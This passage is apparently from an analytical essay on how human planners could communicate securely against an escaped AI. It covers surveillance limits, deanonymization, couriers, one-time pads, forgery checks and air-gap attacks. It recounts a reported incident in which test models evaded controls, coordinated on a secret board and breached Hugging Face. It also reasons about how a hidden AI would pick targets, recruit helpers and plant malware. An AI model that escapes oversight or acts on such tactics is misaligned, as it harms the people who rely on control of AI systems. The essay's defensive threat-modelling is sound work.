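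Computing capacity also limits how much the AI can read, even if it steals that capacity instead of paying for it. Reading 1.35 × 10¹⁴ tokens a day means reading about 1.6 billion every second. If one AI chip reads 10,000 tokens a second with a small model, the job takes roughly 156,000 chips that do nothing else. That many chips would fill a very large data centre, and its owners would investigate why their customers couldn't use it. An AI that is trying to stay hidden would therefore have to read selectively, or gain control of hardware whose owners aren't monitoring it closely.

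Microphone coverage is the hardest limit to estimate. Some people own no phone, and others leave theirs in a bag or in the next room. But the share of conversations the AI hears is larger than the share of phones it has compromised, because a conversation involves at least two people. If everyone carried a phone and the AI had compromised a random half of them, it would hear three quarters of conversations between two people.

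So the labour limit that protected most East Germans gives little protection here. A state or a large company could afford $9.5 million a day, and a rich government could afford even the costlier versions of the estimate. Access to microphones and to computers that nobody is watching remains scarce.

### Too many suspects

Even if the AI overcomes all this and has a transcript of everything, it still has to pick out the very few people who are planning resistance.

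Suppose 1,000 people among eight billion are planning to resist, and the AI has a test that flags 90% of planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. That would be an extremely good test, but it would flag about 8 million innocent people along with 900 planners. A flagged person would have about a one in 8,900 chance of being a planner.

The AI can run a second test on the people it has flagged, and then a third. If each test is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, innocent people quickly drop off the list.

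| | Planners flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 900 | 8,000,000 | 0.01% |
| After two | 810 | 8,000 | 9% |
| After three | 729 | 8 | 99% |

The extra tests would be cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work out who was behind anonymous online profiles, for $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, looking into all 8 million flagged people would cost $8 million to $32 million. Judging whether somebody is plotting is a different task and might take longer, but even ten times the price wouldn't stop a determined, well-funded adversary.

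The weak assumption is that the tests are independent. A man having an affair, for example, speaks vaguely on the phone, leaves it at home on Thursdays and drives to a place where he has no obvious business. Tests of his words and his movements both flag him because he is hiding the affair. Union organisers, crime novelists and people arranging a surprise party may also resemble resistance planners in several ways at once.

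Suppose that 1% of the 8 million wrongly flagged people, or 80,000, resemble planners so closely that each later test flags 90% of them. After two more tests, 64,800 would still be on the list. Only about one in ninety of the people still flagged would be a planner, instead of almost all of them. The AI could improve on this by using kinds of evidence that have less in common, but running one model three times on the same transcript would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

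This protection is limited because the AI doesn't have to start with eight billion people. Perhaps 5,000 people in a country have the authority or the access to isolate a data centre. If the dozen officials are among them, a single test with the same accuracy flags about eleven of the officials and five other people. Base rates protect unremarkable people, but the officials are on a short list before they say anything. Once the AI has identified one of them, it can look at that person's contacts, who are much more likely than the average person to be planners.

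How much the false flags matter also depends on what the AI does next. If it only listens more closely, the 64,800 mistakes just use some computing time. But if it sabotages, threatens or frames everyone on the list, it will harm tens of thousands of people who had nothing to do with the plan, and some of them will try to find out why.

The strikers have the opposite difficulty. In a country of 60 million, the same test would flag 900,000 of the million strikers and only 59,000 others, so the AI would detect the coming strike at once. But it would have 900,000 people to deal with. The Stasi's Leipzig office tapped more calls in the first nine months of 1989 than in all of 1985, and on 15 January 1990 East Germans stormed Stasi headquarters. The Stasi knew about the mass movement but couldn't stop it, though an AI might find ways that the Stasi lacked.

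### The traces of an offline meeting

People who keep their conversations off the network still carry devices that record where they go. A mobile network has to track each phone's approximate location to connect calls, so even an AI with access only to metadata can follow people's movements.

In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues analysed the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. Naming the owner of a trail also requires another source that shows where that person was on those four occasions. An AI that can read calendars and photographs would usually have that information. A phone registered to nobody therefore stops being anonymous soon after its owner carries it through an ordinary week of home, work and the supermarket.

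Location records can reveal a meeting by showing that several phones were in the same place at the same time. Twelve phones in one office block are unremarkable, but twelve phones from seven different ministries in a village hall on a Tuesday evening would stand out, even if the AI heard none of the conversation.

Switching the phones off may not help. Suppose that 2% of phones are off at any given hour. In a city with a million phones, 20,000 are off at any moment, and nothing distinguishes twelve of these from the rest. But if the AI already knows that twelve officials work together, it can check that group separately, and on average only 0.24 of their phones would be off (12 × 0.02). If all twelve go off at seven o'clock and come back on at nine, chance is not a plausible explanation. Switching phones off together therefore exposes a group that the AI already had some reason to watch,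 but is much less risky for twelve people with no recorded connection.

A phone left switched on at home creates a subtler trace, because it sits untouched all evening when its owner normally checks it every ten minutes. This looks less unusual if the owner often forgets their phone.

Even if the planners carry no phones, cameras and number-plate readers may record them on the way to a meeting, and a bystander's phone may pick up the conversation. If ten strangers' phones are within earshot in a café and the AI has compromised one phone in twenty, there is a 40% chance that it has compromised at least one of those ten. Background noise would spoil some of these recordings, as it did for the Stasi, but software may separate voices better than the Stasi's human listeners could.

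The Stasi had to create such traces by hand. Schmole describes how its technicians treated floors with chemical markers so that they could tell from footprints who had attended an opposition meeting. Someone first had to suspect the meeting place and break in. The modern equivalents are in place before anyone suspects anything, and an AI can search old records once it has a target, so a meeting that went unnoticed at the time may become evidence months later.

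However, most of these traces show only that people met, not what they said. A group with an ordinary reason to meet benefits considerably from this uncertainty. The officials benefit less, because an AI that merely suspects them can copy itself elsewhere as a precaution. Information can also leak from air-gapped computers, which can give off detectable signals, and from people who reveal what they know.

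### Identifying anonymous authors

Research from 2026 suggests that language models can often work out who wrote an anonymous text, such as a leaflet or forum post that planners might publish to reach strangers and call for a strike.

Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and usernames from summaries of the users' posts and asked an AI agent with web access to find out who each person was. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. The agent relied on ordinary details such as employers and interests, which a human investigator could also have used, but it took minutes instead of hours.

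Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most anonymous writers, since people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying hard to stay anonymous. A more realistic trial used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The agent looked at 33 of the interviews and, by the researchers' own judgement, identified nine scientists and got two wrong.

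To test larger numbers of people, Lermen and colleagues split the work into stages. A language model extracts revealing details from someone's posts, a search finds the known people whose details are most similar, and a model then reasons about the best candidates and gives a confidence score. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were right, this method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method. Most of the gain came from the reasoning stage, since the new method linked only 4.4% without it.

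The method did far worse on people who revealed less. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users across different film communities, it found only 2.8% of them at the same level of accuracy. In most of their experiments, every anonymous account had a true match among the candidates. An AI looking for the author of a leaflet can't assume that, and when a match is unlikely to exist, the same base-rate problem means that most of the names it produces will be wrong.

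The writing style of a leaflet may reveal who wrote it, even if it contains no personal details. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined a language model's reasoning with measurements of writing style to identify which journalist had written a news article. They report high accuracy, especially when the agent could consult a database. Journalists are easier to identify than a nurse or an electrician who has published nothing, because they leave large samples of signed work for comparison. However, an AI that can read everyone's email also has large samples of writing from people who have never published.

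Zhang and Zhang also used the agent's explanation of how it had recognised an author to guide a rewrite that kept the text's meaning but made the author harder to identify. In this scenario, planners could use this method only on a computer that the AI can't read, because otherwise the AI would see both versions.

The AI needs writing style to identify an author only if it didn't watch the author write. If the author used an isolated computer and a printer, the AI can't see the text until a reader photographs it and sends it to a friend. The strikers have to expect this, because someone will certainly photograph a leaflet that reaches a million people. They would do better to have a public author who accepts the risk, or a text so short and plain that anyone could have written it.

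### What AI agents have reached so far

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available evidence of what AI agents can get into without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also accessed other outside systems, and that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

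The agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a test called ExploitGym (Fortune, 2026), not spying on anybody. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

This incident partly fits the second of the four levels of access, since the agents reached content on servers at a handful of organisations. The systems OpenAI names are research infrastructure and company systems, which are very different from telephone networks, cloud accounts in general and the microphones in billions of phones. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses their developers hadn't noticed, and can coordinate while doing so. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes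 a secret message board the agents used to work together. But planners can learn almost nothing from the incident about the later steps of the chain, since the agents had no reason to transcribe conversations or guess at anyone's plans.

The remaining gap is partly one of scale. Most phones run one of two operating systems, so a single serious flaw could open a great many of them, but staying hidden on that many phones is harder. Suppose that each compromised phone has a one in a million chance per day of having its spyware discovered. A billion compromised phones would then lead to about a thousand discoveries a day, while the officials' twelve phones would lead to one, on average, in more than two hundred years.

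An AI that wants to stay hidden would therefore do better to compromise a few well-chosen phones than everybody's. The officials should assume that theirs are among them well before any sign of universal monitoring. Most of the strikers could reasonably assume that theirs are not, at least early on, although a stranger's phone is safe only if its owner happens not to have been targeted.

Nobody should expect to learn quickly how far the AI has got. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, and eight days later it was still working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to confirm what its models had done. It published its findings on 26 August. An independent analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, published the same day, covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. These investigators had the developer's cooperation, and the agents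 had stopped attacking. A dozen officials with a few days to act would have neither advantage, and would have to choose how to communicate before they knew which level of access the AI had.

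## Meeting in person and carrying messages by hand

Planners who don't know how much the AI can monitor can assume it monitors all their devices, and use speech and paper instead. Meeting in person lets them argue until they agree, but it puts them all in one place. They can stay apart by using a courier, though every question then has to wait for the next delivery.

| | Talk in person | Messages by courier |
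|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Who was in the same place, and the words if a microphone is in range | That somebody travelled, and the words if somebody seizes the message |
| How much it carries | About 9,000 words an hour, with questions answered at once | Anything from a line to a memory card full of letters, with no chance to ask questions |
| How fast it is | Immediate, once everyone has travelled | Days over a short distance, and up to months for a reply |
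| How many it reaches | A dozen in a real discussion, or a few hundred listening | One recipient per delivery, unless recipients make copies |

### Talking in person

The main advantage of meeting in person is that people can question one another without delay. Suppose the dozen officials need five rounds of questions and answers to agree on a diagnosis. They could finish in one evening if they were in the same room. If each round took a week by courier, they would need five weeks, and by then the AI might have left the building they meant to isolate.

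Meeting in person also lets people see who is speaking, whereas on the phone an AI might imitate a colleague's voice. This check works only between people who already know each other. If the officials have never met an engineer, someone both sides trust would have to introduce them. Recognizing a colleague also doesn't reveal whether that person is working for the AI.

Talking in person leaves no record for anyone to seize or search. But twelve people may remember what they agreed slightly differently, so they should at least repeat the hour and their own roles aloud before they leave.

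These strengths depend on keeping devices out. STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2025), a US defence security checklist, warns that wireless devices near a classified discussion can compromise it deliberately or by accident. Even a loyal participant may forget he is wearing a smartwatch. If each of twelve people has a 5% chance of forgetting to leave a device outside, the chance that at least one device gets into the room is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), so someone should check for devices at the door.

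The group also needs a credible reason to meet, because travel leaves traces even when nobody overhears the conversation. A budget meeting already in the calendar is better than a sudden dinner. Travel also limits how often people can meet. If twelve officials each spend two hours on the road and two in the room, one meeting takes 48 hours of their combined time.

### Secure government rooms

The United States government addresses the device problem for some of its staff by banning personal phones, smart watches, flash drives and recorders from secure rooms known as SCIFs, according to Wikipedia's *Sensitive compartmented information facility*. A SCIF may be a room, most of a building, or part of a vehicle, ship or aircraft, and officials can set up a temporary one on site. A common standard covers construction, access and alarms.

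Access is normally limited to people with a security clearance. Isotec Security, which sells entry-screening equipment, notes that people without a clearance need constant supervision and typically have to hand over their devices. The officials could therefore bring in an uncleared engineer, but only if someone with the authority to admit her is available and agrees.

A SCIF also has computers in it. *Portable Electronic Devices in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, a 2005 guideline from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence that has since been replaced, gives as one reason for controlling portable devices that they may interact electrically or optically with other information systems in the room. If the AI has compromised those government systems, it may already have a microphone inside, and an electronic lock could give it a list of everyone who came in. A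 plain room with nothing plugged in may therefore be safer for this purpose than a hardened room full of equipment.

### Bin Laden's couriers

The best-documented courier network of recent times served Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, while he hid in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. His household had no telephone or internet connection. He typed letters on a computer and saved them to small memory cards, which couriers carried away.

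Nelly Lahoud, who studied about 6,000 pages of al-Qaeda's internal communications, describes how bin Laden's messages reached the leadership in North Waziristan in the Hoover Institution's *Al-Qaeda’s Afflictions* (2022). Two brothers guarded the bin Laden household and lived next door. One or both probably took the cards holding the messages to an intermediary, and a courier carried them from there to a second intermediary, who served the leadership. The courier didn't know what he was carrying or where it would end up, and only one person in North Waziristan could take the cards out of their envelope. CBS News had earlier described a simpler method, in which a courier took a flash drive to a distant internet café and emailed the messages from there. Lahoud's account is probably more reliable because it is based on the letters themselves.

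Each leader was to have no more than one or two couriers, and a courier was to meet his counterpart at most twice a week. Liam Collins of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, estimates that a message and its reply took at least a week even within one region of Pakistan. Bin Laden waited up to two or three months for some answers, according to Time's *The Last Days of Osama bin Laden*. At that rate, the officials' five rounds of questions would take ten to fifteen months.

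One of the letters, in a translation published by ODNI, shows how these delays affected decisions. A senior associate tells bin Laden that his advice not to escalate in Yemen is ambiguous, and asks whether the fighters there should seek a ceasefire and on what conditions. He also reports that allies in Somalia are waiting for orders. Another leader had sent a public statement about Turkey, but it was out of date by the time it arrived, so the associates cancelled it. A conversation might have settled each of these problems in a few minutes.

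Bin Laden could still approve senior appointments, issue public statements and send advice, but he couldn't make distant groups obey. In *Letters from Abbottabad*, Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues (2012) studied the first 17 letters released and concluded that he had little control over the groups that used al-Qaeda's name. Collins adds that al-Qaeda mounted no significant attack on the United States while bin Laden was in hiding. But according to a revised CIA account, summarised in Dawn's *Bin Laden nearly slipped out of Abbottabad* (2026), he continued to direct operations from the compound. These accounts may both be right, since he could keep writing orders that nobody was able to carry out.

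Relying on couriers was only part of the reason the organisation struggled. The letters Lahoud studied also describe a shortage of money and constant fear of drones, which made even driving a car to the mechanic dangerous. An organisation with instant messaging would have struggled under those conditions too.

The network failed at the end nearest bin Laden. US intelligence first knew one of the guards, who carried messages, only by an alias. It learned his real name in 2007, according to The Washington Times (2011). In 2010 an intercepted phone call revealed that he was in Peshawar, as 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers* recounts, and agents followed his white jeep, with a rhinoceros on its spare-tyre cover, to Abbottabad. The courier in the middle of the chain knew too little to have revealed much under interrogation, but his ignorance gave no protection against someone following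 the guard home.

The house itself then attracted attention. CIA's *Minutes and Years* lists its high walls, its opaque windows, and the absence of any apparent telephone or internet connection, and says the residents burned their rubbish instead of having it collected. The lack of a telephone was conspicuous because other large houses in the town had them.

The arrangement was also close to breaking down from within. Bin Laden depended on the same two brothers for his messages and his groceries, and Bergen (2016) describes a serious dispute between him and them in January 2011. The brothers said they were exhausted, and bin Laden agreed in writing to move out by September. US forces killed him in May. A month before the raid, his associate had written that he had destroyed his own memory cards and reminded bin Laden to do the same. Lahoud doesn't know whether bin Laden had deleted the letters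 and the CIA recovered them.

### Provenzano's typed notes

Bernardo Provenzano, a head of the Sicilian Mafia, hid from 1963 until police arrested him in April 2006. He ran his organisation through *pizzini*, small typed notes that trusted men passed from hand to hand.

Provenzano's system was slow even over short distances. The Mail & Guardian reports that it took several men two or three days to move a parcel a couple of kilometres. A person could walk that far in about 25 minutes, so the precautions made the delivery take over a hundred times as long. Planners who are as cautious as Provenzano will therefore greatly underestimate delivery times if they estimate them from a map.

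Even so, Provenzano managed a large business through the notes. Giornale di Sicilia's *Il pizzo secondo gli appunti di Provenzano* (2006) describes what investigators found in them: a levy of 3% or sometimes 3.5% on contracts, €1,500 to €2,000 for opening a shop or business, and payment deadlines and extensions. Most of this was routine. Once everyone knows that the levy is 3%, a note is needed only for exceptions, such as a builder who can't pay until June. Letters worked badly for bin Laden, who was trying to persuade groups in other countries to change their strategy. The officials would do better to agree on the rules in advance, as the Mafia did with its rates, and use couriers for exceptions.

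Provenzano's own caution couldn't protect him from other people's mistakes. A woman named Palazzolo sent him parcels and called one of his "postmen" when one was ready. Police could tell from her call and the courier's wary behaviour on leaving her house that a delivery was on its way. Investigators had also followed couriers carrying several notes, some hidden in packages of laundry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Luck Finally Runs Out for Italy's Boss of Bosses*. They moved in when a hand reached out of a farmhouse door for the clean clothes.

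Informers had talked about Provenzano for years without leading anyone to him. One described a trip he had made to Marseille for surgery, according to the Italian state police (Polizia di Stato, 2006). Provenzano's pursuers, like bin Laden's, reached his hideout by following a delivery.

The arrest exposed many other people, because Provenzano had kept his letters. Nine days later, Giornale di Sicilia's *Nel covo le lettere degli altri latitanti* (2006) reported that they included messages from two other fugitive bosses, Salvatore Lo Piccolo and Matteo Messina Denaro. Within a year, prosecutors had deciphered his code, and the notes had helped police identify a courier and discover that some messages travelled on a public bus. Messina Denaro nevertheless kept using *pizzini*. ANSA (2015) reported the arrest of eleven of his key supporters, who had been passing notes about pigs, beans and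 fertiliser.

### Samizdat

A million strikers can't rely on a chain of trusted couriers. The nearest precedent for their problem is samizdat, the banned writing that Soviet readers copied and passed on. Its makers hid who had written and typed a text but wanted as many people as possible to read it, so it didn't matter much if the secret police got a copy.

*A Chronicle of Current Events*, a human rights bulletin, circulated this way from 1968 to 1983. According to *The “Chronicle” in Russian* (A Chronicle of Current Events), the editors and their assistants typed one top copy and five carbon copies, then passed each to a trusted person who did the same. If everyone cooperated, six copies became 36 and then 216, after 43 typings (1 + 6 + 36). If each of these 258 copies had ten readers, about 2,600 people would see the text. The Moscow Times' *The Lost Art of Samizdat* (2011) estimates that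 a book could reach hundreds and perhaps thousands of readers.

This works because nobody has to know many people. An editor needs six reliable acquaintances, and so does everyone who receives a copy. University of Toronto Libraries' *About Samizdat* notes that the bulletin also reached Western media. Its influence therefore went beyond the people who held a typed copy.

The method didn't fully protect people, who could be imprisoned for taking part. Gulag History tells how the physicist Andrei Sakharov, exiled to the closed city of Gorky in 1980, sent appeals to the West with the help of his wife, Elena Bonner, who could still travel to Moscow. In 1984, the authorities arrested her too and confined her to Gorky, which closed that route. Having many people to copy and pass on a text didn't help an author who had only one way to get it to the first typist.

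Samizdat is evidence that an appeal can spread widely without a publisher or a network. It is weaker evidence that a strike could be organized this way, because readers lost very little if they read an issue of the *Chronicle* a month late. An appeal to stop work on Monday has to reach people by Monday, and each retyping could introduce an error in the date.

### One-time pads

A one-time pad, the last of Alice and Bob's safeguards described earlier, can keep a written message secret even if somebody seizes the courier, because nobody can read the message without the key. The key is a list of random letters. The sender and recipient hold identical copies of it, and the sender uses each letter only once.

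To encrypt MONDAY, the sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the message to the next letter of the pad. If a sum is above 25, the sender subtracts 26.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | M (12) | O (14) | N (13) | D (3) | A (0) | Y (24) |
| Pad | X (23) | Q (16) | F (5) | T (19) | B (1) | K (10) |
| Encrypted | J (9) | E (4) | S (18) | W (22) | B (1) | I (8) |

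The courier carries JESWBI. The recipient subtracts the pad, adding 26 to any negative result, and gets MONDAY.

More computing power doesn't help a thief read the note, because the note alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the message. A computer could try all of the roughly 309 million possible pads (26⁶) almost at once. The pad HEFUXX turns JESWBI into CANCEL, but every other six-letter string also has a pad that produces it. Every pad was equally likely, so the thief ends up with a list of all possible six-letter messages and no new reason to prefer any of them.

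*Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, published by Claude Shannon in 1949, proved that no amount of computing can break a one-time pad if the pad is random, at least as long as the message, kept secret and never reused. If the sender encrypts two messages with the same pad, anyone who has both encrypted messages can subtract one from the other. This cancels out the pad and leaves the difference between the original messages, from which a patient reader can often work out both. Provenzano's code had no such mathematical guarantee, and prosecutors solved it within a year.

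A one-time pad also lets people do the dangerous part of the courier's work before the crisis. Two officials who exchanged pads last year could read encrypted messages to each other letter by letter over a tapped phone line, and the AI would learn only that they had spoken and how long the messages were. But they would have to do the arithmetic on paper in case the AI had compromised their computers.

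The drawback is the number of pads. If 50 people all want to write privately to one another, they need one pad for every pair, or 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pads, and each person has to hide 49 of them. At 2,000 letters per pad, enough for ten short messages, the group needs 2.45 million random letters. Drawing them by hand at five seconds each would take about 3,400 hours. A computer could generate them in a moment, but it would have to be one that the AI had never accessed.

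The group could instead send everything through one coordinator. That takes 49 pads and about 136 hours of drawing letters, but the coordinator can read all the messages, and anyone who captures the coordinator's pads can read any later message. *Cryptography*, a university textbook, says difficulties of this kind have limited the pad's commercial use, though armies and diplomats have used it. The pad suits a dozen officials who have to exchange a few dozen words.

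### Telling a genuine note from a forged one

A pad hides a message but doesn't prove who wrote it. Suppose a dishonest courier has guessed that JESWBI means MONDAY. He can subtract MONDAY from JESWBI to recover the pad, XQFTBK, and then use it to encrypt CANCEL as ZQSVFV. The recipient decrypts the altered note, sees no sign of tampering, and stays at home.

An AI that only monitors communications would need a human helper to deliver a forged note. Planners who rely on couriers therefore have to consider that a courier may be working for the AI, and that a false cancellation could do as much damage as a leak.

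The oldest protection against forged messages is a courier whom the recipient knows and trusts. This protection weakens with each added courier, because the last one can vouch only for the person who handed him the note. Al-Qaeda had a similar problem with written orders. An associate who wrote to bin Laden thought that older members might reject a younger man as bin Laden's deputy unless bin Laden announced the appointment in an audio recording. Software can now imitate voices, so a recording would be much weaker proof today.

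People can also agree in advance on a list of words, put the next one in each note and cross it off. The word shows that somebody with the list wrote a note, but a courier could keep the word and change the rest. A check that detects such changes has to depend on the message itself.

For example, suppose the sender and recipient share two secret numbers, 37 and 58, and the message is an hour of the day. The sender multiplies the hour by 37, adds 58, divides by 101 and writes down the hour and the remainder. For 18:00 the remainder is 17, so the note reads "18, 17". The recipient repeats the calculation and accepts the note only if the remainder matches.

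A courier who wants to change the hour to 20 needs the new remainder, 91. The note he has seen, "18, 17", could have come from 101 different pairs of secret numbers, and each pair gives a different remainder for 20, so his chance of guessing right is one in 101. If the two sides replace 101 with the prime number 1,000,003 and choose larger secret numbers at random, his chance falls to about one in a million. They need a new pair for each message, because a courier who saw two different messages made with the same pair could work out both secret numbers.

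A check of this kind does not show that the sender was free to refuse. A frightened official who writes the note with an informant beside her will still do the arithmetic correctly, so her note will pass.

### When the pursuer is an AI

Phone calls helped expose both bin Laden's network and Provenzano's, though neither man used a phone himself. The risk is even greater with an AI, which wouldn't need human listeners to find the one call that mentioned a delivery. A group that keeps its messages offline but arranges the handover by phone reveals the handover, which was the part that mattered in both cases.

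The long survival of these networks is much less reassuring. US intelligence took years to get from an alias to a name, and another three to find the man. An AI that could search old calls, photographs and payments together might do the same work in hours, so planners shouldn't expect to hide from it for a decade. The officials need only a few days, but neither case is much evidence of how often a network fails in its first week. Historians also know the details because these networks failed and other people obtained their papers, so the record leaves out couriers who were never caught.

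A courier walking along a country lane without a phone may be harder for an AI to follow than for a dozen detectives. Police could watch a farmhouse door in the hills above Corleone, but an AI would need a camera that happened to be there, a drone or a person it had recruited. In a city full of networked cameras, the AI would probably have the advantage.

Some of the delay also came from precautions against a specific threat. Bin Laden wanted his couriers to meet under a roof, preferably on a cloudy day, because American aircraft were photographing the area and drones were killing his men. Officials facing an AI with no aircraft could send someone across town on foot within the hour. But they may not know what the AI can use against them, and will be tempted to take every precaution they can think of. The more precautions they take, the closer their delays will come to those of Provenzano,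 whose messages took two or three days to travel a couple of kilometres.

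## Using air-gapped computers and local radio

Bin Laden wrote his letters on a computer that he kept off every network, so his couriers carried them on memory cards. Such a computer is useful for work too long or intricate for paper. The officials could use one to revise a forty-page legal order without retyping every draft. They could also store the plans of every large data centre in the country, or work out whether cutting the power to one would overload the lines nearby.

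Planners would probably need an air-gapped computer most for determining whether an AI has escaped, because the evidence may consist largely of technical logs. Twelve people each reading one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need 58 days to read ten million lines once, while a computer can search them in minutes.

An air gap makes a computer harder to attack. South Korea began separating the networks of major national institutions in 2008, and *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) cites government and financial authorities as saying that security incidents then fell significantly. Hackers still broke into the country's defence ministry in 2016. An air gap can fail if the computer is compromised before it arrives, if somebody installs software or carries a file across, if a person with access helps the attacker, or if the attacker picks up signals the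 machine gives off.

### Manufacture, supply and software

An attacker can tamper with a device before its owner unpacks it. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) gives the example of pagers and radios that exploded in the hands of Hezbollah members in 2024. Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group, had adopted pagers because Israel could track mobile phones, and Israel then used the pagers as weapons. If the officials suddenly ordered twelve laptops with no wireless parts, an AI that read the supplier's email would know which boxes to tamper with, though it would need a person or a machine to do it.

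A computer that has been in a cupboard for years avoids this risk, but its software is out of date. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at the security company ESET, warns that an air gap doesn't stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits". Updating it means bringing in a file from outside, and attackers have hidden malware in installers. For a machine that only edits text, it may be safer to keep the old software, since an attacker can't exploit a flaw in it unless something malicious reaches the machine.

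Staat and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually tamper with the supply chain only once. The AI would therefore have to decide in advance what the malware should do. But some kinds of malware can do harm without sending anything out. If the officials used the computer to generate letters for their one-time pads, for example, the malware could make the letters predictable. The AI could then decrypt any message that the officials encrypted with those pads and read out over the phone.

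### Stuxnet and the USB drive

Stuxnet, the best-known malware to cross an air gap, attacked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* describes infected USB drives as one suspected route into the plant. Stuxnet exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let it run without anyone opening it. It then put code that looked trustworthy onto the controllers that ran the machinery.

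Once malware is on an isolated computer, it can carry out only the attack its makers planned, unless they have a way to send it new commands. An AI could partly overcome this by including a small language model in the malware to choose its actions, since such models take up only a few gigabytes. However, running the model would noticeably slow down an old office computer, which might make someone suspicious.

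Most malware that crosses air gaps steals information, though Stuxnet became famous for destroying equipment. ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 sets of malicious tools then publicly known to have been built to cross air gaps, four of which had come to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 spied on their targets, ran on Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or files that run automatically when someone plugs in the drive.

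Usually, malware on an internet-connected computer copies itself onto a USB drive when someone plugs one in. When someone then plugs the drive into the isolated computer, the malware collects files there and hides them on the drive. The next time the drive is plugged into the connected computer, the malware there sends the files to the attacker. With about half of the 17 sets of tools, the drive could also carry new commands back to the isolated computer. An AI that had compromised an official's everyday laptop could do the same, but it would have to write to the drive as well as read messages, which goes beyond monitoring.

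USB drives were still the usual way across air gaps years later. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the group GoldenJackal had used them to steal data from isolated European government systems at least three times. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a campaign discovered in December 2025 in which a group backed by North Korea used removable media to carry commands and stolen information across air gaps.

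ESET could count only the tools that somebody had found. Isolated computers don't report suspicious files to security companies, and several of the 17 tools had been in use for many years before anyone exposed them. All of them ran on Windows, but that may reflect what the victims used. Planners who chose another operating system would avoid the known tools, but an AI could write new ones. According to TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), hackers aligned with China were already using generative AI to improve their exploits.

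The risk of infecting the isolated computer grows with the number of times a drive crosses the gap. If each crossing has a 1% chance of infecting it, three crossings carry a 3% risk and thirty carry a 26% risk (1 − 0.99³⁰). Printing a document and retyping it at the other end avoids using a drive. At 40 words a minute, a 500-word summary takes about 13 minutes to retype, but a 10,000-word report takes over four hours.

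### People with access

Some of the tools that ESET reviewed involved no internet-connected computer. Somebody at the site apparently prepared the drive, ran the malware and took the stolen files away. An AI would have to recruit or deceive such a person. Deception may be easier, because attackers can leave infected drives around a building and wait for a curious or helpful employee to plug one in.

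*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes an experiment from more than a decade ago that bears on how easily an AI could recruit a helper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played an AI locked in a box and often persuaded human gatekeepers to let him out. But his gatekeepers had agreed to listen to him, while someone guarding an isolated computer can refuse to discuss it with anybody. A more likely problem for the guard is a request from a colleague who doesn't know that an AI suggested it.

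### Signals that leak from the machine

Computers give off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and laboratory researchers have repeatedly used these to make isolated machines leak data over short distances. The ranges and rates below come from a comparison in *LED-it-GO* (2017). The last two columns show how long each kind of leak would take to send a date and hour (12 characters, or 96 bits) or a 2,000-word plan (about 96,000 bits).

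| Signal | Range | Rate | Date and hour | 2,000-word plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 40 cm | 1–8 bits an hour | 12 hours to 4 days | 1.4 to 11 years |
| Sound | About 15 m | 0.25–100 bits a second | 1 second to 6 minutes | 16 minutes to 4 days |
| Radio waves | About 5–10 m | 1–4,800 bits a second | Under 2 minutes | 20 seconds to 27 hours |
| Light | Line of sight | 15–4,000 bits a second | Under 7 seconds | 24 seconds to 2 hours |

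Later results fall within the same broad range. *RAMBO* (2024) reports hundreds of bits a second to a nearby receiver, while *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) reports between 0.2 and 1 bit a second.

In most of this work, the researchers had already put malware on the isolated computer. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) calls a leak that relies on such malware a covert channel and distinguishes it from a side channel, which doesn't require a compromised device. Side channels can reveal an encryption key while a computer is using it. But an attacker who wants a particular document usually has to infect the machine first, and then has to get a receiver close to it.

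ESET found no confirmed case of anyone using these signals in a real attack. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if the 17 sets of tools were a random sample of all such tools, up to 16% of all such tools could still use these signals, at the 95% confidence level. ESET recommends defending against USB drives before the more exotic methods, and planners with little time should probably do the same.

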